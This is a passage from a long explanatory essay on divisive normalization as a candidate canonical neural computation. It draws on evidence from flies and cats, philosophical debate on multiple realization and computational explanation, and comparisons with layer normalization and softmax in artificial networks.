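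Mallatt and Feinberg list neurons, along with sense organs and muscles, among the requirements for consciousness. But vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods all inherited neurons from their common ancestor, so they count as only one sample on this point. Comparing them can't show whether consciousness evolved with neurons because nothing else would work or because neurons were already there.

Comb jellies may provide a second sample. Mallatt and Feinberg cite evidence that these gelatinous sea animals evolved nerve cells independently, since their synapses use a unique set of chemical messengers. Plant cells also produce electrical spikes, using an inflow of calcium rather than the sodium typical of animal neurons. These cases widen the range of materials somewhat, but all involve living cells whose membranes control the flow of charged atoms.

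Natural selection can only modify existing organisms, and none of them has had silicon circuits, so the absence of silicon nervous systems in nature is no evidence that silicon is unsuitable. Animals differ in their chemical messengers, cell types and wiring, so comparing them can show that an operation stays the same when these change. Testing whether it can also work without neurons requires building a system that has none.

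## When an operation deserves to be called canonical

The normalization equation fits recordings from fruit flies, turtles and cats partly because it can take so many shapes. The simple form has only three constants, but the general form is:

R = γ[β + (w₁I₁ + w₂I₂ + …)ⁿ] / [σⁿ + (α₁I₁ᵐ + α₂I₂ᵐ + …)ᵖ]

Each input I now has a weight w, which sets how strongly it drives the cell, and a weight α, which sets how much it adds to the pool. The baseline β accounts for firing without any stimulus, and the pool has two exponents of its own, m and p.

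A cell with ten inputs has ten weights of each kind plus γ, β, σ, n, m and p, which makes 26 constants. Two are redundant, because adjusting γ, β and σ can cancel a change in the overall size of either set of weights. The remaining 24 are more than Olsen and colleagues could have determined from the 20 odour mixtures they gave their flies. Some versions also average the pool over the recent past, which adds a time constant. The model's proponents advise using as few parameters as possible.

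The general equation also includes simpler operations as special cases. If every α is zero, the denominator is a constant and the cell raises a weighted sum to a power. If n is also 1, the cell is a linear filter. The full equation can therefore fit a cell that doesn't normalize. A good fit is evidence of division only if the fit gets clearly worse without the pool.

In *The search of “canonical” explanations for the cerebral cortex*, Plebe (2018) discusses a similar formula by Kouh and Poggio, which divides one sum of powers of the inputs by a constant plus another such sum. With squares in both the numerator and the denominator, it normalizes. With cubes in the numerator and squares in the denominator, it roughly picks out the largest input. For example, if the constant is 1, inputs of 10 and 2 give (1,000 + 8) / (1 + 100 + 4), or 9.6. Plebe objects that the exponents correspond to no biological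 quantity, so putting several operations under one formula is convenient but doesn't explain why neurons perform them.

### Telling division from subtraction

Suppose a cell fires 50 times a second for a test stimulus of strength 20, 25 times when a mask accompanies it, and not at all for the mask alone. Division explains this if the exponent is 1, γ is 100, σ is 20 and the mask adds 40 to the pool, since 100 × 20 / (20 + 20 + 40) = 25. But the mask might instead subtract 25 from the cell's output, with negative results cut off at zero. Or it might subtract about 13.3 from the cell's input, before the response starts to level off. All three accounts fit the three measurements exactly, and only further test strengths separate them:

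| Test strength | No mask | Mask divides | Mask subtracts from output | Mask subtracts from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 80 | 80 | 57 | 55 | 77 |
| 480 | 96 | 89 | 71 | 96 |

A fourth measurement might not help. At a strength of 80, division and subtraction from the output differ by only 2 spikes per second, which a neuron's ordinary variability would hide. Even the weakest test might not separate them, because random voltage fluctuations can occasionally push a cell that subtracts over its threshold and make it fire a little. So the experimenter needs the whole curve of response against test strength, with and without the mask. Olsen and colleagues measured such curves in the fly, which makes their rejection of subtraction credible.

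Subtraction is a serious alternative to division in vision too. Graham (2011), reviewing 25 years of ideas about how the visual system processes patterns, lists divisive and subtractive effects of contrast as separate categories.

Finding that two stimuli together produce less than the sum of their separate responses is even weaker evidence. Song (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, considers a neuron whose firing depends only on its summed input and the curve relating input to output. If that curve levels off, two stimuli that each produce 50 spikes a second might produce 67 together, with no pool involved. Using a mask that doesn't drive the cell avoids this problem.

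### Thirty findings from visual cortex

Sawada and Petrov (2017), in *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*, compared the model with 30 findings from single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1). Their software calculates a model cell's firing rate from a still greyscale image. They used it to simulate dozens of key experiments with one standard set of parameters, consistent with physiological measurements. The simulations reproduced the experiments qualitatively. One set of parameters therefore covers a wide range of findings, but a qualitative match is easier to achieve than a quantitative one, and simulations with still images don't cover direction selectivity.

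Researchers standardized the divisive-normalization model of V1 neurons because laboratories had been using different versions of it. The Journal of Neurophysiology's podcast about the work, *Standardizing the divisive-normalization model of V1 neurons* (2017), calls the model "widely used and heavily personalized". If each laboratory alters the equation to suit its own data, their successes don't jointly support one model.

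Sawada and Petrov's remedy is to let the constants differ between neurons but keep them fixed for any one neuron. Sawada and Petrov, in *Identifying Falsifiable Predictions of the Divisive Normalization Model of V1 Neurons*, show how this makes the model testable, using the constant that governs a cell's firing when there is no stimulus. A simplified version shows the reasoning. Let the cell add β to its drive, square the result, and divide by σ² plus the squared contrast:

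R = 100(c + β)² / (σ² + c²)

With σ at 10 and β at 5, contrasts of 0%, 20% and 100% give responses of 25, 125 and 109. This rise and fall is called supersaturation, and physiologists have seen it in some V1 cells. Setting β to −5 makes it act as a threshold, and the response then keeps rising, from 45 at 20% contrast to 89 at 100%.

The same constant affects how sharply the cell is tuned. Suppose stripes of a less preferred width drive the cell half as strongly as the preferred ones but activate the pool equally. When β is 5, the less preferred stripes produce 27% of the preferred response at full contrast and 36% at 20% contrast, so the tuning widens as contrast falls. When β is −5, they produce 22% at full contrast and 11% at 20% contrast, so the tuning narrows. A cell with a positive baseline should also reveal inhibitory regions in its receptive field, because inhibition can reduce its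 baseline firing.

Sawada and Petrov therefore predict two groups of simple cells. Cells in the first group have inhibitory regions, supersaturate, and have tuning that widens at low contrast. Cells in the second have no inhibitory regions, don't supersaturate, and have tuning that narrows at low contrast. These three properties could combine in eight ways, so the model rules out six. The prediction is firmest for cells with a high baseline, β. In the simplified version of the model, the response peaks at a contrast of σ²/β. If β is only 0.5, that peak is at 200%, but a grating's contrast can't exceed 100%, so the cell would seem not to supersaturate.

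Studies also disagree about which cells belong to the pool. *A Normalization Model of Attentional Modulation of Single Unit Responses* describes the usual assumption, that the pool includes cells of every preference and so its activity depends only on contrast. But *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, which estimated both the filters and the pool from V1 cells' responses to natural images, found a pool that favours particular orientations. *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* (Fang, Bloem and colleagues, 2023) used brain scans and found that the standard model couldn't account for the relative responses to straight, parallel lines and to curved ones. With a tuned pool, parallel lines excite cells that strongly suppress one another, while curved lines spread the activity over many orientations.

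Repairing the model by tuning the pool to orientation could undo one of its first successes, because the untuned pool explained why responses level off at the same contrasts for every orientation. If a tilted grating added only a quarter as much to the denominator as a preferred one, it would need twice the preferred grating's contrast to produce half its own maximum response. A weakly tuned pool might account for both findings, but experimenters would have to check both in the same cells.

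### Five kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether an operation is canonical. The operation should recur in systems that differ in other ways. Its formula should predict new data without new constants, and should predict them better than rival formulas. Changing the parts of the circuit proposed to carry out the operation should change the response as the formula predicts. The operation might also serve a similar role wherever it occurs.

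| Evidence | Lateral inhibition | Divisive normalization | Motion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Crab and vertebrate eyes, loosely defined | Fly smell and cat vision, with one equation | Fly and mouse, with steps in a different order |
| New predictions | Dip and peak at an edge in the crab | New odours in the fly; partly in human cortex | Drifting gratings; poor in natural scenes |
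| Rival formulas | Disinhibition favours the recurrent form in the crab | Beats subtraction in the fly; disputed in cortex | Two-spot tests favour a combined design in the fly |
| Intervention | Cutting the crab's plexus abolishes it | Blocking GABA removes most suppression in the fly | Removing T4 and T5 or starburst cells abolishes it |
| Shared role | Emphasizing differences between neighbours | Making responses depend on relative strength | Finding the direction of motion |

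Prediction is the hardest of these tests to pass by luck. *A Two-Stage Cascade Model of BOLD Responses in Human Visual Cortex* used simple controlled images to fit a model that includes a normalization stage, then predicted brain-scan responses to 35 objects. The model accounted for 59% to 72% of the explainable variance in four visual areas, less than it had for the controlled images. These figures don't show how much normalization contributed, because it is only one stage of the model.

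Comparing normalization with rival accounts can isolate its contribution. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* tested whether a weighted sum, a weighted average or normalization best predicts the response to two objects from the responses to each alone. Its results favour normalization. Another rival is sparse coding, in which a population represents an image with as few active cells as possible. One such model reproduces cross-orientation suppression, suppression by surrounding patterns and orientation tuning that stays constant as contrast changes, without a separate adjustment for each. But sparse coding specifies a goal, which a network might reach partly by normalizing, so both accounts could be right.

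One operation can have many mechanisms, so evidence against a mechanism is not necessarily evidence against the operation. For example, cross-orientation suppression survived when experimenters blocked GABA-A receptors, which counts against inhibition through those receptors as the mechanism, but not against normalization. A more direct test would raise or lower the activity of the normalization pool by a known amount and measure whether the response curve shifts as far as the normalization equation predicts.

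A shared role seems the least important criterion, because a canonical operation is supposed to serve many different problems. Odour recognition and contrast vision can both use division even if their purposes differ. According to Louie and Glimcher (2019), the form of the algorithm is conserved, and the normalization model's flexibility comes from the choice of pool.

Motion detection plays the same role in flies and mice, but it is hard to call canonical because it is a single task, not an operation that nervous systems apply to many tasks. The standard detectors also perform poorly outside the laboratory. *Divisive normalization processors in the early visual system of the Drosophila brain* found that none of three motion-detection algorithms fully accounted for motion in natural scenes and that detection was unreliable in dim light or at low contrast, and it proposes adding normalization.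 Coincidence detection, one ingredient of motion detection, is a better candidate for a canonical operation because brains also use it to locate sounds and to strengthen synapses.

By these criteria, the case for normalization is strongest in the fly's antennal lobe and good but less settled in the mammalian cortex. Lateral inhibition is probably more widespread, but only because the term is so broad.

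### The search for one cortical circuit

Neuroscientists first applied the term "canonical" to a circuit. In 1989 Rodney Douglas, Kevan Martin and David Whitteridge proposed a "canonical microcircuit" for the cerebral cortex, based on recordings from cats. According to Plebe, they wanted to explain how a tissue that looks so uniform can support vision, hearing, planning and the control of movement.

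Cell counts published in 1980 suggested that the cortex was strikingly uniform. A column 30 micrometres across contained about 110 neurons in most cortical areas of several mammals, and about 270 in the primary visual cortex. A 2013 recount found 14% fewer neurons but confirmed that the number was constant, although other researchers have reported twofold or threefold differences between areas.

Similar numbers of cells don't guarantee a common circuit, however. In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) argued that after nearly four decades neuroscientists still disagreed about whether a canonical circuit exists, in its anatomy or its function. They suggested looking instead for an array of reusable operations, with normalization as one candidate. They also noted that deep learning networks, which are similarly uniform, had made little progress in reasoning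 or language. That part of the argument is out of date, because large language models repeat one kind of processing block many times and handle both. Their success shows that a uniform architecture can support varied abilities, but it doesn't show that the cortex has a uniform architecture.

A simulation by Haeusler and Maass shows how hard it is to establish what the wiring contributes. They connected about 500 model neurons in the proportions found in real cortex and gave the network simple tasks, such as telling two sequences of spikes apart. It did better than a network with randomly scrambled connections, but the advantage nearly disappeared when the scrambling preserved the number of connections each cell had.

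Some researchers still defend the idea. In *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation*, Granier, Wilmes and colleagues (2025) propose that a few blueprints for how cell types connect can describe most cortical wiring. The simplest version would have one blueprint for connections within an area, one for signals passing forward to other areas and one for feedback. Granier and colleagues acknowledge that areas and species differ, but treat these differences as variations on a shared plan.

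Plebe accepts that the cortex is uniform enough to justify the search for a canonical circuit, but he objects that the proposals describe a finished adult circuit and ignore how it develops. In newborn ferrets, experimenters redirected nerve fibres from the eye to the relay that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then developed clusters of cells tuned to the orientation of lines, and the animals could use it to see. This suggests that the two areas begin with much in common and that their inputs reshape the wiring. If every connection in a patch of visual cortex had the average strength for its type, the cells would no longer prefer particular orientations.

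He makes the same complaint about canonical computations, since the normalization equation doesn't explain how a cell came to prefer one pattern over another. One can reply that the equation is only meant to describe what happens to a response once the cell has its preferences, whatever produced them. Douglas and Martin have themselves come to accept that rules of development are needed.

The argument about silicon doesn't depend on whether cortical areas share the same wiring, because normalization in flies and cats could be canonical even if every area were wired differently.

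### Neurons without interactions

A different challenge is that most neurons may do something simpler than any of these operations. Lynn (2025), in *Simple low-dimensional computations explain variability in neuronal activity*, asked how well one can predict a neuron's activity from other neurons without assuming that their effects interact. He divided recordings into short time windows and classed each neuron as active or silent in each window. The least committal model consistent with how the output relates to each input separately is a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve:

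P(active) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is 1 if that input is active and 0 if not. Artificial neural networks have long used the same formula.

| Recording | Neurons recorded | Inputs needed (median) | Variability explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse hippocampus | 1,485 | 214 | over 90% |
| Mouse visual cortex, natural images | 11,445 | 108 | 91% |
| Roundworm brain | 128 | 5 | 62% |

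"Variability" here means uncertainty about whether the neuron will be active in a given window. In the hippocampus, 15 well-chosen inputs removed half of this uncertainty. Randomly chosen inputs removed almost none until the model included nearly every cell. The model also predicted 99.85% of the correlations between a hippocampal neuron and pairs of other neurons, although Lynn hadn't fitted it to those correlations.

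This may leave more room than it seems to for normalization, in which the effect of one input depends on the others. Lynn's definition of a computation without interactions is broad enough to include coincidence detection. If b is −15 and each weight is 10, the probability of firing is under 1% with one active input and over 99% with two. The formula fails for a cell that fires when exactly one of its two inputs is active.

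It can also imitate suppression by a mask. With b at −3.9, a weight of 5.3 for the test and a weight of −1.6 for the mask, the cell is active 80% of the time for the test alone, 45% for the test with the mask, and almost never for the mask alone. As in the earlier example, stimuli that are either on or off can't distinguish division from subtraction. Classing neurons as active or silent also discards much of what the normalization equation describes, since responses of 80 and 44 spikes per second may both count as active.

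Lynn chose the inputs from the other recorded cells by how well they predicted the output, without knowing which cells were connected, and he notes that the weights may partly reflect causes that the cells share. If a mask suppresses a cortical cell and its neighbours alike, a weighted sum of the neighbours' activity will predict the cell's activity well, even though division has already taken place upstream.

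Lynn's results make weighted summing with a soft threshold a strong candidate for a canonical computation, with evidence from both a mammal and a roundworm. They also mean that an experimenter can't expect to detect normalization in ordinary activity recorded as on or off. The experimenter would have to measure graded responses while varying the test and mask stimuli independently, then check whether a weighted sum of the cell's actual inputs still predicted its output.

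## Whether one equation with many mechanisms is one kind

The fly's antennal lobe and the cat's visual cortex follow the same normalization equation, but probably through different mechanisms. They might be two examples of one kind, or two different things that happen to fit one formula. Step 3 of the argument about silicon, which places the operation at a level above the tissue, holds only if they are one kind. The philosophers who disagree about this mostly accept the same experiments, but they dispute what counts as explaining a circuit and what makes a category more than a convenient label.

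### Explaining why a circuit normalizes

Many philosophers of neuroscience are mechanists, who think explaining what a part of the brain does means describing its components, what each one does and how they are arranged. In 2011 David Kaplan extended this view to mathematical models. He argued that a model explains something to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and its equations to causal relations between them. In his view, a more accurate and detailed model explains more, other things being equal.

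In *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, Chirimuuta (2014) argues that normalization doesn't fit this pattern. Heeger's 1992 model was a rough sketch of inhibition between cortical cells. Two years later he and Matteo Carandini proposed shunting inhibition as the mechanism, but later recordings counted against it. The model's proponents then kept the equation and stopped tying it to any one mechanism. If more detail always made a better explanation, they should have replaced shunting with the correct mechanism. Chirimuuta thinks they were right not to, because a model detailed enough to include the chemistry of one circuit would no longer apply to the others, and researchers would miss what the circuits have in common.

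On her account, the equation helps explain why a circuit is organized as it is. The explanation relies on efficient coding, the principle that neurons should transmit as much information as they can with limited resources. One way neurons can do this is to avoid repeating each other's signals. A high-contrast scene drives many visual cells strongly at once, so each cell's activity partly repeats what the others signal.

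Suppose the contrast of a scene is either 1 or 10, and two cells each have a drive equal to the contrast times 1 or 3, depending on the pattern in their part of the scene. If the first cell's drive is 30, the contrast must be 10, so the second cell's drive can only be 10 or 30. Dividing both drives by the contrast, which is roughly what a large pool does when σ is small, leaves each cell with 1 or 3, and knowing one cell's value no longer helps predict the other's. In 2001, Schwartz and Simoncelli showed in simulations that normalization can reduce this kind of dependence in early vision and hearing.

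Mechanists often say that a good explanation should let us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Chirimuuta argues that explanations based on efficient coding do this. If natural images had different statistical patterns, a different form of normalization would suit them best, and she cites work that links short-term adaptation in the visual system to changes in these patterns.

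She says that computational explanation is distinct from mechanistic explanation but not independent of it, because biology loosely constrains which computations a circuit can perform. She also distinguishes her view from the stronger thesis that completely non-biological systems could realize minds, which she says critics have "rightly challenged". One can therefore accept her account of flies and cats and still deny that silicon could realize a mind.

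### Abstract models of mechanisms

Kaplan replied in *Neural Computation, Multiple Realizability, and the Prospects for Mechanistic Explanation* (2017) that arguments like Chirimuuta's confuse the scope of mechanistic explanation and the relevance of multiple realizability. An account of how GABA divides a fly's responses has only flies in its scope, so it can leave out cats, just as an account of petrol engines can leave out electric motors. If circuits normalize in several ways, each mechanistic explanation will cover fewer cases but may still explain those cases well.

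Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, argues that efficient coding doesn't explain why normalization is so widespread either. Normalization serves at least six purposes in different systems, including adjusting the eye's sensitivity to the available light, recognizing an odour at different concentrations and picking out the strongest of several inputs. If normalization's many mechanisms rule out a single mechanistic explanation, its many purposes should rule out a single explanation by purpose. Chirimuuta offers a more general answer, that neurons can often transmit more information when the average activity of the population suppresses their firing. But this answer is too general to help much in predicting where normalization occurs.

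Wajnerman Paz also argues that explaining why a brain area uses a strategy requires knowing how the area works. He discusses a calculation by Attwell and Laughlin of the cheapest way for neurons to represent 100 different conditions. With one active cell per condition, the brain needs 100 cells. With two active at a time it needs only 15, because 15 cells form 105 different pairs. Ten cells form 120 groups of three, and nine cells form 126 groups of four. Every cell uses some energy at rest, and an active cell uses an extra amount that rises with its firing rate. Taking one cell's resting cost as the unit, the totals are:

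| Active cells | Total at 0.62 spikes per second (extra cost 1) | Total at 4 spikes per second (extra cost 6.4) | Total at 40 spikes per second (extra cost 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | 101 | 106 | 164 |
| 2 of 15 | 17 | 28 | 143 |
| 3 of 10 | 13 | 29 | 202 |
| 4 of 9 | 13 | 35 | 265 |

At the lowest rate, three or four active cells use the least energy, while at the higher rates two do. This is a good example of an explanation that shows what would happen if conditions were different. But it explains a real brain area only once recordings show that the area's neurons use the code that takes the least energy. That requires finding out which cells fire and how their activity combines, which Wajnerman Paz counts as describing a mechanism. Similarly, someone who explains normalization by its benefits must also show that the circuit performs division.

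He considers the normalization equation itself an abstract model of a mechanism. It includes the division of the response by pooled activity, which makes a difference to suppression by a mask, but omits the chemistry, which could vary without changing that suppression. In a companion paper, *A mechanistic perspective on canonical neural computation*, he describes canonical computations as basic components that different mechanisms share and arrange in different ways.

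Chirimuuta and Wajnerman Paz both accept that one can describe what the fly and the cat share without mentioning chemistry, but they disagree about whether to call this a description of a mechanism. The argument about silicon depends more on how much the two circuits share than on what the description is called.

In *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, Fuentes proposes a stricter test than a shared equation. Two abstract mechanisms are of the same type if they have the same general components, such as logic gates, performing the same activities with the same interactions. By this test, a feedforward normalization circuit and a feedback one would be different types, even though their steady responses are identical. The fly's circuit may well be feedforward, but the cat's is less certain. So the evidence establishes that the two circuits relate inputs to outputs similarly, but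 not that they are the same abstract mechanism.

### Shapiro's dilemma

In a 2000 paper, Shapiro argued that the idea of multiple realization is incoherent. A winged corkscrew and a waiter's corkscrew with a single lever, for example, do the same job. If they differ in the causal properties that let them do it, he said, they are two kinds of thing, not one kind with two realizations. If they don't differ, there is only one realization. Applied to normalization, the dilemma suggests that if GABA does the dividing in one animal and synaptic depression does it in another, "normalization" is just a label for two different things.

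Weiskopf accepts that the mechanisms belong to different kinds, but denies that this prevents them from also belonging to one higher-level kind. He thinks a functional category is a kind if it recurs as a component in successful models of what organisms can do. This excludes categories that no science needs, such as "things that can be knocked over with a feather".

One of his examples is the central pattern generator, a circuit that produces a rhythm for walking, swimming or digestion. Researchers simulated a three-neuron version from the lobster's digestive system with many combinations of connections and cell properties, and 452,516 of these circuits closely matched the real rhythm. Szücs and colleagues removed a circuit from a lobster, replaced one neuron with an electronic one, and could get the circuit to produce the same overall rhythm. This comes close to replacing tissue while preserving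 an operation, although the other neurons were still alive and the circuit produced a digestive rhythm, not a mental state.

Normalization meets Weiskopf's standard well because it appears in successful models of smell, contrast vision and attention. Research on cats also helped Olsen and colleagues predict the responses of flies. But we can't always learn about one thing by studying another that follows the same equation. Radioactive decay and cooling coffee both follow an exponential curve, but studying how coffee cools doesn't help explain why atoms decay.

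However, only the form of the equation carried over from cats to flies, and the experimenters had to measure its constants again. Weiskopf concedes that functional kinds often support few general truths about all their members. He doubts, for example, that all short-term memory stores share many properties. His kinds are reusable building blocks, but the argument about silicon needs mental kinds, with generalizations that hold for machines as well as animals. If normalization is a kind only in Weiskopf's sense, we can infer very little about a chip that normalizes beyond how its responses depend on pooled activity.

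### Coarse and fine descriptions

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in 1999 that multiple realization seems common only because philosophers describe minds in far less detail than brains. Philosophers treat human and octopus pain as the same state, for example, but emphasize every difference between the two brains. Bechtel and Mundale thought that if the descriptions were equally detailed, mental states and brain states would correspond much more closely.

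Their objection applies to normalization too. In detail, the fly and the cat don't perform quite the same function, because the exponents tend to differ and the two pools are made up differently. We could therefore say that there are two functions, each with its own mechanism. But we could also describe them more coarsely. In the fly, GABA makes the receptor neurons release less transmitter. If Freeman and colleagues are right about synaptic depression in the cat, the axons entering the cortex probably release less transmitter too. At that level of detail, there is one function and one mechanism, which is to weaken the signal before it reaches the cell.

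Weiskopf replies that scientists can legitimately combine a coarse description of a function with a fine description of its mechanisms, provided they have independent reasons for using each. Physiologists have such reasons here. They distinguish GABA inhibition from synaptic depression because the two respond to different drugs and follow different time courses, whether or not either normalizes anything. They also need the broad category of normalization to list possible mechanisms and rule them out one by one, as they did in the cat.

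The usefulness of such a list is weaker evidence for multiple realization than Weiskopf suggests. A physiologist with five candidate mechanisms may find that every animal uses the same one, so experiments have to show that different animals actually use different mechanisms.

### Testing the fly and the cat

Polger and Shapiro have each proposed conditions for deciding when mechanisms differ enough. Shapiro compares two mechanical watches with springs of slightly different lengths, so that one runs fast and the other slow. The springs differ, but this affects only how well the watches keep time, so he counts them as one realization. Polger (2009) set out four conditions, which can be applied to suppression by a mask in the fly's antennal lobe and the cat's visual cortex:

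1. *One system of classification groups the two cases together.* The normalization equation does this, although for the cat it uses the contrast of the stimulus instead of the measured activity of the pool.
2. *Another system of classification separates them.* Physiology seems to do this, since GABA blockers have removed most of the suppression only in the fly. But this shows what the cat's mechanism isn't, and nobody has established what it is.
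3. *The features that separate the two cases are among those that put them in the same group.* This excludes irrelevant differences, such as the fact that one circuit serves an antenna and the other an eye. GABA is relevant because blocking it removes most of the effect that M stands for in the equation.
4. *The mechanisms differ more than the functions do.* Two glomeruli in the same fly would probably fail this condition. The mask suppresses VM7 more than DL5, but GABA seems to act in both, much as a spring drives both the fast watch and the slow one. The fly and the cat probably pass, because they differ in what causes the suppression and not just in how strong it is. But there is no common scale on which to compare a difference between exponents with a difference between GABA and synaptic depression, so this is a matter of judgement.

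Shapiro requires the differences between the mechanisms to have consequences beyond small differences in the function. The fly and cat mechanisms also seem to meet this condition, since a drug that blocks GABA would disrupt one and might leave the other working.

These conditions are hard to satisfy. Polger argues that the ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process vision are not a case of multiple realization, because the rewired cortex came to work just as visual cortex normally does. Suppression by a mask in the fly and the cat is a better candidate, but that could change when physiologists identify the cat's mechanism. If most of the suppression comes from inhibition earlier in the visual pathway, the cat is more like the fly than it now appears.

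The case is also weaker for the way the response to a single stimulus levels off. Synaptic depression contributes to this in the fly and may do so in the cat, so the third condition might not hold. Only half of the normalization equation might therefore be multiply realized.

### Literal computation or useful simplification

The debate so far has assumed that the circuits actually compute what the equation describes. In her 2014 paper, Chirimuuta wrote that neurons and circuits perform canonical computations, though she also called computation one perspective on the brain among several. Her 2024 book, *The Brain Abstracted*, is more sceptical. In *Interpreting Neurocomputational Models*, a summary of one chapter, she contrasts two ways to understand a successful computational model. On the literal interpretation, the brain performs the computation in the model. On the analogical interpretation,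 which she prefers, the brain is like a computer in some respects, and the comparison helps researchers by letting them ignore most of the biology. She points out, for example, that the nervous system doesn't divide neatly into inputs, outputs and a calculation between them.

If she is right, the normalization equation's success in flies and cats shows that the same simplification works for both. It doesn't show that either animal literally divides one quantity by another, which step 1 of the argument about silicon seems to assume.

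Sprevak, in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models*, agrees that computational models simplify the brain, but says this is no reason to deny that brains compute. A pocket calculator literally computes, yet saying that it adds is a simplification, because addition applies to all numbers and the calculator can handle only those that fit its display. Software engineers also simplify when they describe a computer as running the program they wrote, because another program, the compiler, has often reordered or replaced many of its steps.

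In the discussion after Sprevak's comment, Chirimuuta replied that we know calculators compute because people built them to match the arithmetic closely enough to be useful. Evolution didn't design brains that way. Engineers also design digital computers so that software can be treated independently of hardware, whereas in living things structure and function tend to depend on each other. Sprevak suggested that animals must solve computational problems to survive, and that natural selection could shape brains to do so. Matthen added that even if evolution didn't work like an engineer, it could have produced a computer.

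Chirimuuta's caution is reasonable for a model that only fits data, but Olsen and colleagues also measured the pool's activity in the fly and blocked its effect, so the equation describes a real causal relationship there. This doesn't prove that the fly computes anything, since equations also describe the motion of planets, which don't compute them. A defender of the literal interpretation would also have to argue that dividing is part of the circuit's function, and explanations based on efficient coding could support that claim.

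Chirimuuta also compares computational models of the brain with weather simulations. A weather simulation reproduces some of the relationships in the atmosphere but not its material, so nobody takes it for actual weather. She finds it implausible that brains are an exception and that a model of a few functional relationships could reproduce what a brain does. A good reply in the case of normalization is that dividing one number by another is still division when a computer does it, whereas simulated rain isn't wet. It is much less clear whether a simulation of pain would be actual pain.

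Chirimuuta's argument is directed at digital computers, and she allows that brains may be much more like analogue ones, in which function depends more closely on physical structure. Burnston (2024), in *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted*, criticizes the book for neglecting analogue computation, since neuroscientists now readily describe changing patterns of activity across a population of neurons as computations. He also finds it inconsistent of her to say outright that the brain could not be a computer, because she holds that every scientific framework is a simplification, which must include a framework in which the brain isn't a computer.

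## The same operations in trained artificial networks

An artificial neural network is a program made of simple units that pass weighted sums of their inputs through a curve or threshold. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the network's error on a task. The units have no membranes or chemical messengers, so a canonical operation that a network performs doesn't require them. A network may perform an operation because engineers built it in, because it came with wiring copied from a brain, or because training produced it without engineers designing it in. The last case is the best evidence that the task itself favours the operation.

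### Layer normalization and softmax

Engineers put layer normalization into many networks, including transformers, the type behind large language models, because it improves training. For a layer of n units with summed inputs z₁ to zₙ, it replaces each input with:

ẑᵢ = (zᵢ − μ) / √(s² + c)

Here μ is the mean of the n inputs, s² is their variance and c is a tiny constant, such as 0.00001. The pool is every unit in the layer. The operation subtracts the pool's mean and divides by approximately its standard deviation.

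Softmax turns a set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. A language model uses it to turn its scores for possible next words into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

Softmax divides the exponential of each competing option's score by the sum of these exponentials, so the pool is all the options. It has no subtraction step, but adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result, because doing so multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

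For comparison, take three cells that share one pool and follow the biological equation with an exponent of 1:

Rᵢ = γzᵢ / (σ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃)

With γ at 100 and σ at 1, the three operations give:

| Inputs | Biological equation | Layer normalization | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 14, 29, 43 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 15, 31, 46 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 20, 30, 40 | −1.2, 0, 1.2 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 |

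Doubling the inputs hardly changes the biological responses and doesn't change the output of layer normalization, but in softmax it increases the largest input's share of the output. Adding 1 to every input changes only the biological responses. Layer normalization can produce negative outputs, whereas firing rates can't be negative. The constant σ in the biological equation lets a weak stimulus produce a weak response. The constant c in layer normalization only prevents division by zero, so a faint pattern comes out as strong as a bold one.

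Softmax has the same form as the biological equation if σ is zero and each cell's drive is the exponential of its score. Varma (2026) proposes in *A Hierarchical Energy-Based Model for Multimodal Cognition* that brains could use divisive normalization to choose among speech sounds or words, but this is a theoretical suggestion, not a finding about any circuit.

### Training inhibition to normalize

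Layer normalization in artificial networks and normalization in animals may help for different reasons. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits*, Eyono, Levenstein and colleagues (2026) trained networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units to recognize clothing in images whose brightness varied at random. Built-in layer normalization improved accuracy, especially when brightness varied widely.

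They then replaced it with two groups of inhibitory units, one that subtracts and one that divides. Training adjusted these units only to bring the mean of the excitatory activity to 0 and the mean of its square to 1. The units learned to do this more closely than subtractive inhibition alone did, but the networks still recognized images less accurately than those with built-in layer normalization.

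The explanation lay in how the networks learn. During training, each unit receives an error signal δ, which indicates how a change in its input would affect the network's error. Layer normalization changes this signal to:

δ̂ᵢ = [δᵢ − mean(δ) − ẑᵢ × mean(δẑ)] / √(s² + c)

The inhibitory units had normalized the activity but not the error signals. When Eyono and colleagues applied the normalization formula directly to the error signals, the networks matched the accuracy of those with layer normalization. Subtracting the mean error, which would turn signals of 5, 6 and 7 into −1, 0 and 1, was enough to match that accuracy. Dividing the signals without subtracting the mean was not enough.

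The main benefit in these networks came from a subtraction that affects learning, whereas the evidence from flies and cats is about a division that affects how cells respond to a stimulus. Lateral inhibition could also subtract the mean error in a brain, but only if brains send error signals of this kind, which is uncertain.

### Where division helps a network

In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) built division into a recurrent network, whose units feed back to one another. The network divides each excitatory unit's drive by a constant plus the activity of inhibitory units, which track the excitatory units. The network had to remember an angle after the cue disappeared or, in another task, keep updating an angle using a signal of how fast that angle was changing.

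An angle can take any value, so the network needs a continuous ring of nearly stable states. On the updating task, two standard types of recurrent network tended to break the ring into separate stable points. If such points lay 15° apart, a memory of 37° might drift to 30° or 45°. The network with division kept a smoother ring. A network with subtraction could still hold a fixed angle, but its ring broke up when the input kept changing. This is evidence that division helps with the task, but not that a network would learn it through training.

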